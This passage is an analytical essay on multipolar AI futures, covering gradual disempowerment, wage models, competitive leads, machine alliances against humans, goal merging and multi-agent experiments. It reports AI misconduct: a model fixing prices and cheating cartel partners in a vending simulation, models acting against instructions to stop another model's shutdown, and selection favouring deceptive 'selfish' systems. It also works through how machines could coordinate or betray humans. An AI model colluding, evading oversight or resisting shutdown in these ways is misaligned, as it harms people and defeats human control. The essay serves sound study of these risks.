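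Having several guardians might create that fear. If one refused to step down at the end of its term, the others could cut off its supplies or protect the humans who stopped obeying it. Nobody could do this to a single godlike ruler. But this check would work only if the other guardians preferred returning power to humans over taking the wards for themselves, and they might see a successful human withdrawal as a threat to their own positions.

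People would also need to be able to govern again. After two generations of good machine government, there might be nobody alive who had run a court, a central bank or a power grid. A cautious handover would keep some towns and institutions entirely under human management, even if they performed worse, to preserve these skills. It would also let a region withdraw on its own, because requiring all of humanity to agree would make withdrawal nearly impossible.

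A vote to renew a guardian might not be reliable. A guardian that taught the voters, answered their questions and chose their news could probably win without falsifying ballots. A result of 95% in favour would be hard to interpret unless rival guardians had been free to argue against renewal and people had recently seen someone leave the guardian's care and do well.

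## The sceptics' case: competition could displace humans without any attack

People could at least argue about a handover to AI guardians before deciding on it. Sceptics of a multipolar world worry that people could lose power without anyone deciding to take it or give it away. In this scenario, called gradual disempowerment, AI systems replace people step by step in work, government and culture. Each replacement looks sensible at the time, but eventually human wishes have little effect on what happens.

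The AI researcher Jan Kulveit and co-authors gave the argument its best-known form in 2025. In Mohseni's summary, they hold that economies, states and cultures have served people partly because they relied on human labour and thinking, and that automation ends this reliance. Machines could displace humans in this way without allying against them or even disliking them. Competition makes this harder to avoid, because a hegemon could keep people in important jobs and accept the cost, while a company or country with rivals would fall behind if it did so alone.

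### Why institutions have needed people

Companies need workers, and workers spend their wages on food, housing and entertainment, so much of the economy produces what people want. Once machines do the work, companies no longer need to pay those wages, and more of their customers may be other automated companies.

Governments need people to pay taxes, fight and staff offices, and these people can refuse. Britain gave the vote to nearly all adult men in 1918, after a war that had needed millions of them, and men who had served could vote from the age of 19. A government with an army of machines would not have had that reason to share power.

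Culture depends on people too, because people create ideas and pass them on. A movement that left its followers unable to work or feed themselves would not last long. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes that mostly criticises Kulveit's argument, accepts this point. If machines produced everything, an ideology that was bad for people could survive much longer, since its followers would no longer have to support themselves.

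Today, people who lose out in one of these areas can often get help from another. Workers with low pay can vote, and citizens whose government ignores them can strike. Automation would weaken both remedies at about the same time. A strike costs an employer nothing if machines already do the work, and a government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to fear its voters. AI might also write most of what those voters read. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) describes the state that Kulveit and his co-authors expect as run effectively by AI but without democratic participation.

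Oil states give some idea of what happens when a government no longer needs its people's taxes. Oil made Equatorial Guinea one of the richest countries in Africa per head, but most of its people stayed poor, and the president who seized power in 1979 was still in office more than forty years later. Norway also became rich from oil but remained a well-run democracy. It had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, which suggests that good institutions can outlast some of the reasons for them. But Norway still needed its citizens as nurses, soldiers and officials, so it never faced the full problem, in which a government doesn't need its people's work either.

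### Wages when machines can do every job

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo studies an economy in which AI can do all valuable work if it has enough computing power. He finds that wages in that economy converge to the cost of the computing that would do the same work.

Suppose the computing needed for an hour of bookkeeping costs 50 cents. No employer would pay a bookkeeper much more than that, because a machine could do the work instead. The wage wouldn't stay much lower either, because employers would then hire people to save on computing, so a bookkeeper would earn about 50 cents an hour. If she is also good at calming angry clients, and a machine needs $2 of computing an hour to do that equally well, she can switch to that work and earn up to $2 an hour.

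How well she could live on this depends on prices. Restrepo argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much in real terms as they did before such AI existed. To prove this, he imagines some of them moving to a zone without AI and producing what they used to produce. In an efficient economy this move couldn't raise total output, so their work outside the zone must already be worth at least as much as what they would produce inside it.

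The proof does not show that wages would stay at today's level or above, because the earlier economy in it has no computing at all. The zone would also need land and energy, and its residents would have to outbid the machine economy for them. Restrepo acknowledges this second weakness, though he expects AI to help expand the supply of land and energy.

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, reach a similar long-run result and show how suddenly wages could fall. In their model, automation first raises wages because machines make the economy richer while human work remains scarce. Later, workers crowd into the few tasks left for people, and wages fall. The table applies their formula to one of their examples, in which capital is ten times as abundant as labour and tasks are poor substitutes for each other.

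| Share of tasks that machines can do | Wage, if the wage without automation is 1 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 |
| 50% | 2.4 |
| 82% | 6.8 |
| 87% | 4.4 |
| 90% | 1.6 |
| 91% or more | 1.0 |

Wages lose about 85% of their peak value even though 9% of the tasks can still be done only by people. Rising pay would therefore give workers little warning of the fall. The example assumes a fixed amount of capital, and wages would hold up better if people built new capital quickly enough. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), Korinek's later summary, describes a simulation in which machines take over every task within five years and wages begin to collapse in year three.

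Wages need not collapse if some work stays human. Korinek and Suh find that wages can rise forever if enough tasks always remain too complex to automate. Society could also reserve some jobs for people, such as those of priests and judges, which they call "nostalgic jobs". Reserving the jobs of judges and lawmakers would let people keep some authority as well as income, but a country that did this might be at a disadvantage against one with faster machine officials.

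*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) suggests that physical work might stay human because moving around and handling objects takes a lot of computing power. In this extension of Restrepo's model, labour can keep a share of income for a long time, but it keeps that share forever only if machines can never do the work or computing power stops growing. Superintelligences would presumably be good at designing robots, so physical work is a weak hope for people living alongside them.

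Restrepo thinks many jobs may never be worth automating. As Fortune (2026) put it, most of what people do "simply isn't important enough to bother replacing". Hotels and live music, for example, might employ people indefinitely. But workers' pay still couldn't rise above the cost of automating their jobs, so they could stay employed while losing almost all their economic importance.

A rough calculation shows how soon that might happen. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* puts the world's AI computing capacity in 2025 at about 10²² operations per second. Restrepo puts the figure for a human brain at between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸. Eight billion brains would then equal 800 to 800,000 times the 2025 capacity, a level AI computing would reach after about 10 to 20 doublings. If AI could do all essential work by then, labour would receive at most half of all income, and its share would keep falling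 towards zero.

### Living on capital

People could live on what they own instead of what they earn, as in Hanson's retirement plan. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out that if machines receive no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. Competition doesn't obviously change this, because a person can let an AI run a business unsupervised and still keep the profits. If machines did earn wages, governments could tax them heavily. If output grew a hundredfold, even a 1% tax would raise as much as the whole economy produces now. Restrepo suggests paying everyone a universal income, or treating computing power as a public resource and sharing out its returns.

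This is a good answer to the fear that people must become poor, but it is less reassuring for people who own little. The World Inequality Lab estimates that the poorer half of the world's adults held about 2% of its wealth in 2021. They would depend on redistribution, but voters can redistribute only what their own government can tax. If most of the machines are in the United States and China, voters in Kenya would have no say over the tax on those machines. Governments competing to attract data centres might also keep their taxes low.

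Payments from a common fund also last only as long as they have political support. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil wealth since 1982. In 2016, after oil revenue fell, the governor cut the dividend by about half, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. In 2018, Alaskans elected a governor who had promised to pay it in full. They could do this because their votes still decided who governed, a power the sceptics expect people to lose.

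Owners might also lose control of what they own. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, compared them to kings in an interview with Wilbin. Kings once owned everything and had absolute power, yet many ended up as figureheads. He imagines people who formally own an economy hundreds or thousands of times larger than today's but neither produce anything nor make its decisions, and he thinks others might stop respecting their ownership. He isn't certain of this, partly because keeping humans alive would be very cheap.

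### Production chains with no culprit

Andrew Critch's 2021 essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* describes how companies could stop serving people without anyone intending it. In his main story, software firms begin selling tools that do a manager's job. Companies that use the tools make decisions faster and win business, so others have to adopt them too. Automated companies in construction, utilities and other industries start trading mostly with one another. Within a few years they replace nearly all their staff, who leave with generous retirement packages.

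Goods are cheap and plentiful, so regulators looking for harm to consumers find none. Even the boards can't tell whether their companies still serve people or merely keep them content. By the time the answer is clear, people depend on the companies too much to shut them down. The companies eventually use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

Critch retells the story twice with the same ending, first with engineers losing their jobs before managers and then with banks that automate to keep up. He compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one walker, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Fixing or closing one company would likewise leave its competitors on the same path. In the banking version, some countries loosen their rules to attract automated companies and boom, and stricter countries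 have to relax theirs or fall behind. Critch therefore wants to reduce the competitive pressure as well as make individual systems safer.

The story is weakest near the end, where the companies destroy things their human owners need to live. Owners who still controlled their companies would surely object. Critch answers that the companies' real goals lie in large, opaque networks that developers trained for productivity, so the companies no longer do what their owners would want. Misalignment is therefore a large part of the story. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes the same criticism of the whole argument, finding it convincing only when AI is misaligned or a few people end up with the power.

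People have also stopped harmful production that had no single culprit. Oil companies began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s, and public-health experts warned almost immediately that it would poison people. Governments banned leaded petrol one after another, and in 2021 Algeria became the last country to stop selling it for cars. The bans worked, but they took about a century, even though the regulators could think as fast as the companies.

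### Which AI systems would spread

Competition could also change the machines themselves. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AI systems are subject to natural selection because they differ from one another, new versions resemble old ones, and some designs spread faster than others. He expects selection to favour "selfish" systems, meaning those whose spread leaves others worse off, whether or not they intend it. For example, an AI told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it, so it will generally do better in business. For the same reason, a system that spends less on human welfare should have an advantage wherever that spending does not benefit its owner.

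A small growth advantage can be enough for careless AI agents to overtake careful ones. Suppose 1% of AI agents neglect human welfare and their numbers grow by 12% per generation, while the careful majority grows by 10%. The careless agents become half of the population after about 255 generations. That takes 255 years if a generation lasts a year, but only about five if it lasts a week. Hendrycks expects very short generations because developers, and eventually AI systems themselves, can copy and edit software quickly.

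But people select many of the systems that spread, and they mostly want helpful ones. Hendrycks puts usefulness first among the traits likely to spread. In the example above, if people found and retired just 2% of the careless agents in each generation, the careful ones would grow faster. Mohseni writes that reliable sanctions can keep a population of AIs aligned, including developers retiring misaligned systems and customers leaving them.

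Customers are good at noticing when a product harms them. They have much less reason to give up an AI that serves them well by cheating strangers, and in a multipolar world many of those strangers would live in other countries. As Hendrycks notes, a system can also spread by appearing useful when it isn't. Customer choice therefore seems likely to produce AI that pleases its users, but laws and inspectors would have to protect everyone else.

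### Warnings and resistance

A gradual process gives people time to react, and they could use AI to understand it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* imagines truthful, superintelligent assistants telling the leaders of governments and AI companies that they will lose power if they continue on their present course. Only a few dozen people would have to agree on a change, and because they would deal with each other repeatedly, they could give each other reasons to cooperate. The notes rate the disempowerment of everybody, with alignment solved, as about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. This is one writer's guess after a couple of days' work, but the reasoning is sound within its limits, since presidents and chief executives have strong reasons to protect themselves.

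Those few dozen people could save themselves without saving anyone else. Ordinary citizens could have their own AI advisers to represent their political interests, which would help a great deal while they still had votes or labour to bargain with. Advisers can warn workers that they are losing influence, but can't make their labour valuable again.

People may not want honest advisers either. The same notes describe a scenario meant as the best case against their own conclusion, with about 20 leading AI companies and hundreds of others adapting their products. Customers prefer assistants that flatter them and play down distant dangers, so companies sell more of those. Some people still buy truthful assistants, but others dismiss the warnings as attacks on their way of life. Over time, more and more resources go to AI activities that benefit nobody. No machine seeks power in this scenario,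 and its main assumption, that people like flattery, is a modest one.

Jedlička doubts that society would decline so quietly. He argues that Kulveit's scenario includes feedback that worsens the danger but none that limits it, and almost no political conflict. In his view, people would react to what they expected AI to do as well as to what it had already done. Their reaction could cause a sudden social break, which he calls a "social singularity", before the technology they fear arrives.

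Public resistance has stopped finished technology before. Austria built a nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, but just over half of voters opposed opening it in a 1978 referendum, and it never ran. Most Americans in the Blue Rose survey said they would stop AI from advancing if they could, so a similar revolt is easy to imagine. But Austria gave up little because it had other sources of electricity, whereas a country that gave up AI while its rivals kept it might lose its markets and its ability to defend itself. A revolt in only some countries might therefore just shift power to the others. Jedlička gives a reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth, but the conflict he expects could also do a lot of harm.

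### Jobs and delegation in 2026

Past automation has mostly been good for wages. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) estimate that the fall in labour's share of income accounted for 16% of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019. They also estimate that further automation should raise wages in all twelve industrialised countries they studied.

This is evidence against the idea that a falling labour share must make workers poorer. It is consistent with Korinek and Suh's model, in which wages also rise with automation for a long time before they fall. If both are right, wages in today's economies have not yet reached their peak. The American wage figures end before current AI systems appeared, and they cover machines that took over some tasks but left people plenty of others. They can't show how close the peak is, or how fast an economy with several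 superintelligences would pass it.

The evidence on delegation is about private life. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined how people use AI assistants and found that some users received complete scripts for personal decisions involving their values and apparently followed them word for word. Others treated the AI as an authority. Among conversations that users gave feedback on, those with the potential for this kind of disempowerment became more common over time, but the cause is uncertain.

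People who follow an AI's script are still far from losing power permanently. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and have no realistic way to regain it. Someone who sends a message that an AI wrote can write the next one herself or switch to another assistant. Her habit suggests that people may willingly hand over decisions, even important ones, but it is very weak evidence about whether they could take those decisions back from a superintelligence. Better evidence would come from a hospital or ministry that had left its decisions to AI for several years and then tried to make them itself.

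## Would the machines stay divided?

Competition can push people aside only while there are competitors. Management, partnership, and tutelage under more than one guardian also assume that power stays divided among several machines. That division could end if one machine got so far ahead that the others no longer mattered, or if the machines combined and acted as one.

### What a head start is worth

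Suppose two developers improve their machines along the same path, one *h* months behind the other, and ability doubles every *d* months. The leading machine is then always 2 to the power of *h*/*d* times as capable as the other. With a three-month lead, it is eight times as capable if ability doubles monthly and about 1.2 times as capable if ability doubles yearly.

| Ability doubles every | One month ahead | Three months ahead | Nine months ahead |
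|---|---|---|---|
| Month | 2 | 8 | 512 |
| Three months | 1.3 | 2 | 8 |
| Year | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.7 |

These ratios are easier to calculate than to interpret, because ability has no natural unit. Eight times as many chips is clear enough, but nobody can say what eight times the skill at diplomacy would be.

A machine that improves itself might not keep doubling steadily, either, because each step could be harder than the last as the easy ideas run out. Suppose its rate of improvement rises only with the square root of its ability, so that ability grows with the square of time. When the follower has been improving for three months, a leader that started three months earlier is four times as capable. When the follower has been improving for a year, the leader is about 1.6 times as capable, and after five years, 1.1 times.

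Each step might instead get easier as the machine becomes a better researcher. Rivals could then be very close a year before one of them leaves the others behind. For example, if the rate of improvement rises with the square of ability, then on paper ability becomes infinite at a definite date. A year before the leader reaches that date, it is only 1.25 times as capable as a follower three months behind. A month before, it is four times as capable, and three days before, about 31 times.

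In other fields, ideas have mostly become harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated in 2020 that keeping up the regular doubling of chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. AI might be different because the product can do the research. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) describes a loop in which a better model supplies more research labour, which adds to total research effort, which produces a better model. Davidson thinks AI labour has already roughly doubled the speed of research without running short of computing power for experiments, though a shortage could still slow it later. He now expects AI to automate its own development much sooner than he previously thought, but is only moderately more confident that runaway progress would follow.

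AI progress could also slow because many new training methods help only in very large training runs, which are slow and expensive to test. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, expects this effect to be weak. His conclusion relies on a guess about how companies measure their progress, and he asks them to publish the data.

How fast a lead grows also depends on the length of each improvement cycle. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) mentions outside estimates that the largest training runs take three to four months. If a machine has to train a successor to get much better, a developer three months ahead is about one generation ahead. The lead could grow much faster if the machine could improve without retraining, for instance by rewriting the software around it.

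### From a technical lead to power

A leader has to turn its advantage into power before its rivals catch up. The United States had the world's only atomic bombs from 1945 until the Soviet test of August 1949. Some people, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, suggested threatening war while the monopoly lasted, but the United States never forced the Soviet Union to stop its programme. It had few bombs at first, a war would have been terrible, and most Americans didn't want one. A machine might have fewer scruples, but it would still need a way to use its lead quickly.

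Many routes to power are slow. Elections come every few years, chip factories take years to build, and even a very profitable company would need time to buy most of the world's computing power. Breaking into rivals' computers could be much faster. A leader that got in could delete the rival machines or quietly spoil their training. If the leader is only a few months ahead, computer security may therefore matter more than armies or money. The defenders would have machines almost as capable as the attacker's and would be working on systems they knew well.

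Rivals can also combine against a leader. If strength adds up, a machine 1.2 times as strong as each of its rivals loses to any two of them, while one eight times as strong as each can beat seven at once. Napoleon defeated Austria, Prussia and Russia separately or in pairs for years, and lost when all three fought him together in 1813. They took so long to unite partly because he kept making separate peace deals with them. A leading machine could likewise make concessions to its rivals one at a time to keep them from uniting, and they might be slow to notice the danger.

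Human empires and companies also stop growing because they become hard to control. Officials pursue their own interests, and leaders don't know what is happening in the provinces. A million copies of one machine, all with the same goals and able to share information almost instantly, might have much less trouble with this. They could then keep growing past the size at which a human organisation would stall or split, so the long history of failed attempts at world empire is weaker evidence than it seems that the machines would stay divided.

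Defences that keep a dangerous machine from taking over would usually also stop a well-aligned leader from disabling its misaligned rivals. People who prefer a divided world have to accept this, and it is a real drawback if most of the machines turn out to be misaligned.

### The race in late 2026

The best publicly tested models were closely matched in the autumn of 2026. When Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that compares AI models, launched a new version of its Intelligence Index on October 27, an Anthropic model ranked first. Google took the lead a day later (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026), but Anthropic was first again by November 17 (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). The next day, a new Google model came within about a point of OpenAI's best (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release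 cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026).

| Best score on the index | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 27 | 58 | 57 | 50 |
| October 28 | 58 | 57 | 59 |
| November 18 | 62 or more | 62 | 61 |

Google had been far behind, with its last large model scoring 30 on the previous version of the index. Its successor, released in September after more than seven months, scored 53 and drew level with OpenAI's best, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). The leader also varies by subject. On the research group Epoch AI's index, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, but Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* shows Fable ahead on software, by 167 to 164.

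These scores suggest that no single company dominates, at least for now. They cover only models that companies have let outsiders test, so a company could have a larger lead with a model it has kept to itself. The size of a gap also depends on the test. When Artificial Analysis moved to its new index, with harder and mostly private tests, the gap between the best model and the best open-weight one (a model whose developer lets anyone download it) grew from 3 points to 12.

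The trend in pretraining loss suggests the opposite. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, after the first and largest stage of training, so lower is better. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist published the figures for the company's models since 2022 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times as fast. At the new pace, a three-month lead means a difference in loss of 0.039, up from less than 0.006 and as much as OpenAI used to gain in 21 months.

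A runaway lead might begin like this if AI is speeding up its own development, but there are more ordinary explanations. gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, much of the fall reflects delayed progress, and the pace should slow.

Other measures show less of a break. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026) reports that two broad indexes of capability showed no change in trend when OpenAI's loss did. The evaluation group METR suggests that models may differ in how well they use long answers, which loss doesn't capture. Loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers train a model by rewarding good results. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the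 example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which have about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) shows that Anthropic's loss has been falling as well. Faster progress by everyone makes each month of lead more valuable but doesn't determine who will be ahead.

AI progress has sped up before without producing a permanent leader. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributes it to models trained to reason at length. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, looks at companies separately and reports that progress roughly doubled in speed at OpenAI in 2024 and at Anthropic in late 2025. OpenAI pulled ahead after its speed-up, and Anthropic caught up after its own. This looks more like two companies adopting the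 same method at different times than like a feedback loop that keeps favoring the leader. The pattern would be less reassuring if the next method let its first user automate research before anyone else had it.

China is further behind, mainly because it has fewer good chips. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite pictures of cooling equipment to estimate that one of China's largest AI data centres has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times as much. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the Chinese site will reach 141,000 in early 2028, about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity today. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about a twenty-fifth as much total computing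 power as Nvidia.

A gap in chips doesn't translate directly into a gap in ability. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind. With a nine-month lead, the leading models would be 1.7 times as capable if ability doubles yearly and 512 times as capable if it doubles monthly. The danger of China's lag therefore depends mostly on how fast AI improves itself.

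The three leading companies are all American, so the balance among them is more fragile than it looks from the scores. If the US government felt threatened, it could order them to pool their chips and models, as the United States and Britain pooled their atomic research in 1943. The result would be one American machine, or family of machines, with far more computing power than any Chinese rival.

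### Alliances against humans

Machines could also form an alliance without any government telling them to, even if their goals differed. A machine trying to prove theorems and one trying to build telescopes would both need chips, energy and land, and humans hold most of each. If the two could take these from humans together, each would have more for its own project. Thane Ruthenis argued in a 2023 post, listed in LessWrong's *Multipolar Scenarios*, that common sense favours such an alliance even between machines misaligned with each other. They would think at similar speeds and could exchange detailed plans in seconds, much faster than humans could coordinate.

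An alliance of machines against humans could break down after it wins. Suppose humans hold 60 of 100 units of resources and two machines hold 20 each. A war against humans would destroy 10 units, so the machines could have 45 each if they won. But one machine is slightly stronger and might turn on its partner once humans are defeated. With a 90% chance of winning, the weaker machine can expect 40.5 units if its partner keeps the bargain. If it stays loyal to humans, it keeps 20. It should therefore join only if it thinks the chance of its partner keeping the bargain is above 20/40.5, or about 49%.

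Humans can raise that figure by making victory less likely or by paying machines to stay loyal and inform on plotters.

| Chance that the alliance beats humans | Trust needed if a loyal machine keeps 20 | Trust needed if humans raise this to 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 49% | 74% |
| 60% | 74% | Joining is never worth it |

The calculation assumes that the machine believes humans will reward its loyalty. It also leaves out any punishment for failed plots, which would make joining even less attractive. Joining would be more attractive if the calculation included the chance that the other machines go ahead anyway and treat a loyal one as an enemy.

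History has examples of both outcomes. In 1912 Bulgaria, Serbia, Greece and Montenegro attacked the Ottoman Empire and took nearly all of its land in Europe. Bulgaria and Serbia had agreed beforehand how to divide Macedonia, with the Russian tsar as arbiter for the part they couldn't settle. A month after the peace treaty, Bulgaria attacked Serbia and Greece over the division. It lost, and the Ottomans retook Edirne while their enemies were fighting each other.

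Russia, Prussia and Austria were more successful with Poland. They divided it in three steps between 1772 and 1795, didn't go to war with one another over the shares, and between them still held all of it in 1914. Each was strong enough to defend what it had taken, so none had to rely much on the others' word. Brin wants rival machines to be roughly equal so that they can check each other, but by the same reasoning, roughly equal machines would also have the least to fear from each other after a victory over people. One clearly stronger machine would make an alliance harder to trust, but it would bring back the danger of a hegemon.

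### Merging goals

Machines might solve the problem of trust by merging. Two of them could jointly build a successor that pursues both their goals, give it everything they own, and shut themselves down, so that neither is left to cheat the other. The economist John Harsanyi showed in 1955 that, under standard assumptions, a group that never passes up an option better for all its members acts as if it were maximising a weighted sum of their goals. The weights could reflect each machine's strength before the merger.

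Weights alone don't guarantee a fair division. Suppose the successor controls 100 units and gives the first goal a weight of 0.6 and the second 0.4. If each goal's value is the number of units spent on it, every unit adds more to the weighted total when spent on the first goal, so the second gets nothing. If the value is instead the logarithm of that number, each extra unit adds less than the one before, and the best division is 60 to 40. Machines whose goals never reach diminishing returns would have to write the division into the agreement.

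The machines might also disagree about the future. Andrew Critch showed in 2017 that when two parties have different beliefs, the best deal for both gives more weight over time to the interests of whichever party predicts events better. Each would accept it because each expects to be right. This makes mergers possible between machines that disagree about who would win a war, a disagreement that often prevents ordinary peace deals.

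A merger would still require each machine to prove what its goals are and that it hasn't hidden a copy of itself somewhere. Software, unlike people, can open its code to inspection, but today's developers can't read a model's goals from its billions of internal numbers. Each machine would also gain by exaggerating its strength. Superintelligences may overcome these problems, but nobody knows how they would.

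The successor could easily become a hegemon, but it might be less bad for people than a machine that had conquered the others. If one of the parties were an aligned machine, the combined goal would give some weight to human interests.

### Drexler's reply

The engineer Eric Drexler thinks developers can make it difficult for AI systems to act together. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) questions the assumption that advanced AI must consist of a few general agents with long-term plans. People could instead use many systems for limited tasks, such as designing a part, looking for faults in the design, or estimating its cost. They could train the systems differently, give them different information, and end each task before the systems can build a relationship. Highly capable systems could then check each other's work without having a shared project of their own.

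Having more systems makes a plot less likely to succeed only if the systems differ. Suppose 20 systems would all have to keep quiet for a plot to succeed, and each has a 5% chance of reporting it. If their decisions are independent, the chance that none reports is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36%. With 50 systems it is about 8%. But if the systems are copies that all decide alike, the chance stays at 95% however many there are.

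Some commercial pressures favour variety. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (Singer and Garzino Demo, 2026) argues that varied groups of AI agents should make more scientific breakthroughs than a single very capable one. In one of its examples, a misleading study in the 1950s led most researchers to blame stomach ulcers on excess acid, but a few dissenters kept investigating bacteria and turned out to be right. If varied groups do make more breakthroughs, developers will want several kinds of AI even if no law requires it. But the agents in these groups would be working together, and Singer and Garzino Demo think group work has fewer drawbacks for AI agents than for people. A developer who trains different machines to work together well may also be teaching them the skills they would need to form an alliance.

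Other pressures make machines more alike. Developers that fall behind can train their models on a stronger model's outputs, a practice called distillation. This helps keep several machines close in ability, but it also gives them similar habits and perhaps similar flaws. Ahmed notes that Chinese laboratories now face a crackdown on distillation. Preventing it might leave machines more varied but less equal in ability.

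Customers also like AI that can run a whole project, the kind of general agent Drexler hoped to do without. His reply works best where a government or company can choose how to set up its own systems, such as when it uses several AIs to check a dangerous experiment. It is much harder to apply to independent developers, none of whom can decide how varied the others' machines will be.

### How current AI agents deal with each other

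Current AI agents sometimes join forces when it is profitable. In early 2026 the company Andon Labs tested models in a simulated market where each ran a competing vending machine and tried to finish the year with as much money as possible. Within a single game, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded three competitors to fix prices, at $2.50 for most items and $3 for water. It also cheated the other members of this cartel by sending them to expensive suppliers while keeping the good ones to itself.

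Pricing programs can raise prices without communicating. Trivedi and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Emilio Calvano and colleagues in which simple learning programs set prices against each other over many rounds. The programs learned to charge more than the competitive price, though nobody had programmed them to collude. When one cut its price, the other did the same for a while, and then both gradually raised their prices again. A human inspector looking for secret messages between the programs would not have detected the collusion.

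Agents can also fail to cooperate when all of them would gain. In a 2025 experiment by Yuxuan Li and Hirokazu Shirado, each model had 100 points and could keep them or put them in a common pool, which the experimenters doubled and shared equally. If all four players contribute, each ends with 200 points, but a player gets back only half a point for each point it contributes. Reasoning made the models less cooperative. OpenAI's GPT-4o contributed 96% of the time, while its o1 model, which reasons at length before it answers, contributed 20% of the time.

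Sharing a resource over time should be easier, because agents that take too much now will have less to take later. In a 2024 experiment by Giorgio Piatti and colleagues, five agents fished a lake that held up to 100 tons, and whatever they left doubled each month up to that limit. They could have taken 10 tons each a month forever. Most models emptied the lake, and even the best kept the resource going in fewer than 54% of runs. Agents that could talk to each other did better. Models have improved a lot since then, so the failure is weak evidence about what superintelligences could manage, but the benefit from talking will probably last.

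Trivedi and colleagues imagine a similar failure among booking agents. The agents make reservations they may not need in order to get the best tables for their users. The restaurants' own AI systems respond by overbooking, and hundreds of people can't get dinner while tables stand empty. So machines that remain divided can still harm people, even if each does what its owner asked.

Agents bargain well enough to be useful. Anthropic let Claude models buy and sell belongings for 69 of its employees, and the models made 186 deals worth a little over $4,000. Employees with the stronger model got better prices, but those with the weaker one generally didn't notice they were losing out. People might notice even less if their machines were negotiating an alliance.

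Models from different companies don't all behave alike, which gives Drexler some support. In 2025, Kenneth Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros ran tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Google's models exploited opponents that cooperated too readily, OpenAI's kept cooperating even when this hurt their results, and Anthropic's were the quickest to forgive. Some of these models would have been unreliable partners in a plot that included all three. But researchers at the University of California, Berkeley reported in 2026 that leading models sometimes acted against their instructions to keep another model from being shut down.

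All these agents could lose a round and play again. A machine that joined an alliance against people would have to consider that its partners might destroy it afterwards. That could make it far more cautious than an agent setting the price of water in a vending machine.

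## What protects humans once machines no longer need them?

Machines may eventually be able to run their mines, power stations and chip factories without human help, whether they stay divided or form an alliance. Two recent models lead to nearly opposite conclusions about how people would fare. In *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (revised June 2026), the economist Henry Thompson argues that even a selfish superintelligence would usually stop short of taking everything. Mohseni argues that trade protects people only while they have leverage. Both models work out what follows from a few simple assumptions and are not forecasts. Thompson and Mohseni disagree mainly about one of those assumptions.

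### Thompson's selfish machine

Thompson imagines a machine whose goal is to make paperclips and that gives no weight to human welfare. It needs zinc, which humans own, and it can either buy the zinc or steal it. Thompson asks what would make stealing a bad choice for the machine as humans get weaker.

In the mildest case, humans can still punish the machine by taking back the zinc and fining it, or by cutting its electricity and computing power. The machine prefers unpunished theft to trade, and trade to punishment, so it trades if it expects humans to punish theft. They will do so only if they lose more from the theft than from punishing it. Suppose humans lose 5 units by punishing. They would punish a theft of 8 but not a theft of 4, so a clever machine would steal 4. Humans might punish small thefts anyway to discourage later ones, but this version of the game has only one round. Thompson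 accepts that people might tolerate some theft, as they tolerate some crime because preventing all of it would cost too much.

Next, he supposes that the machine is too strong to punish but that equally strong machines rule elsewhere. If it takes everything, people move part of their production to a rival's territory and don't come back. The machine can avoid this by skimming, or taking little enough that people stay. Stealing everything earns it *S* in the first year and *s* in each later year, when fewer people are left to rob. Skimming earns it *T* every year, which is less than *S* but more than *s*.

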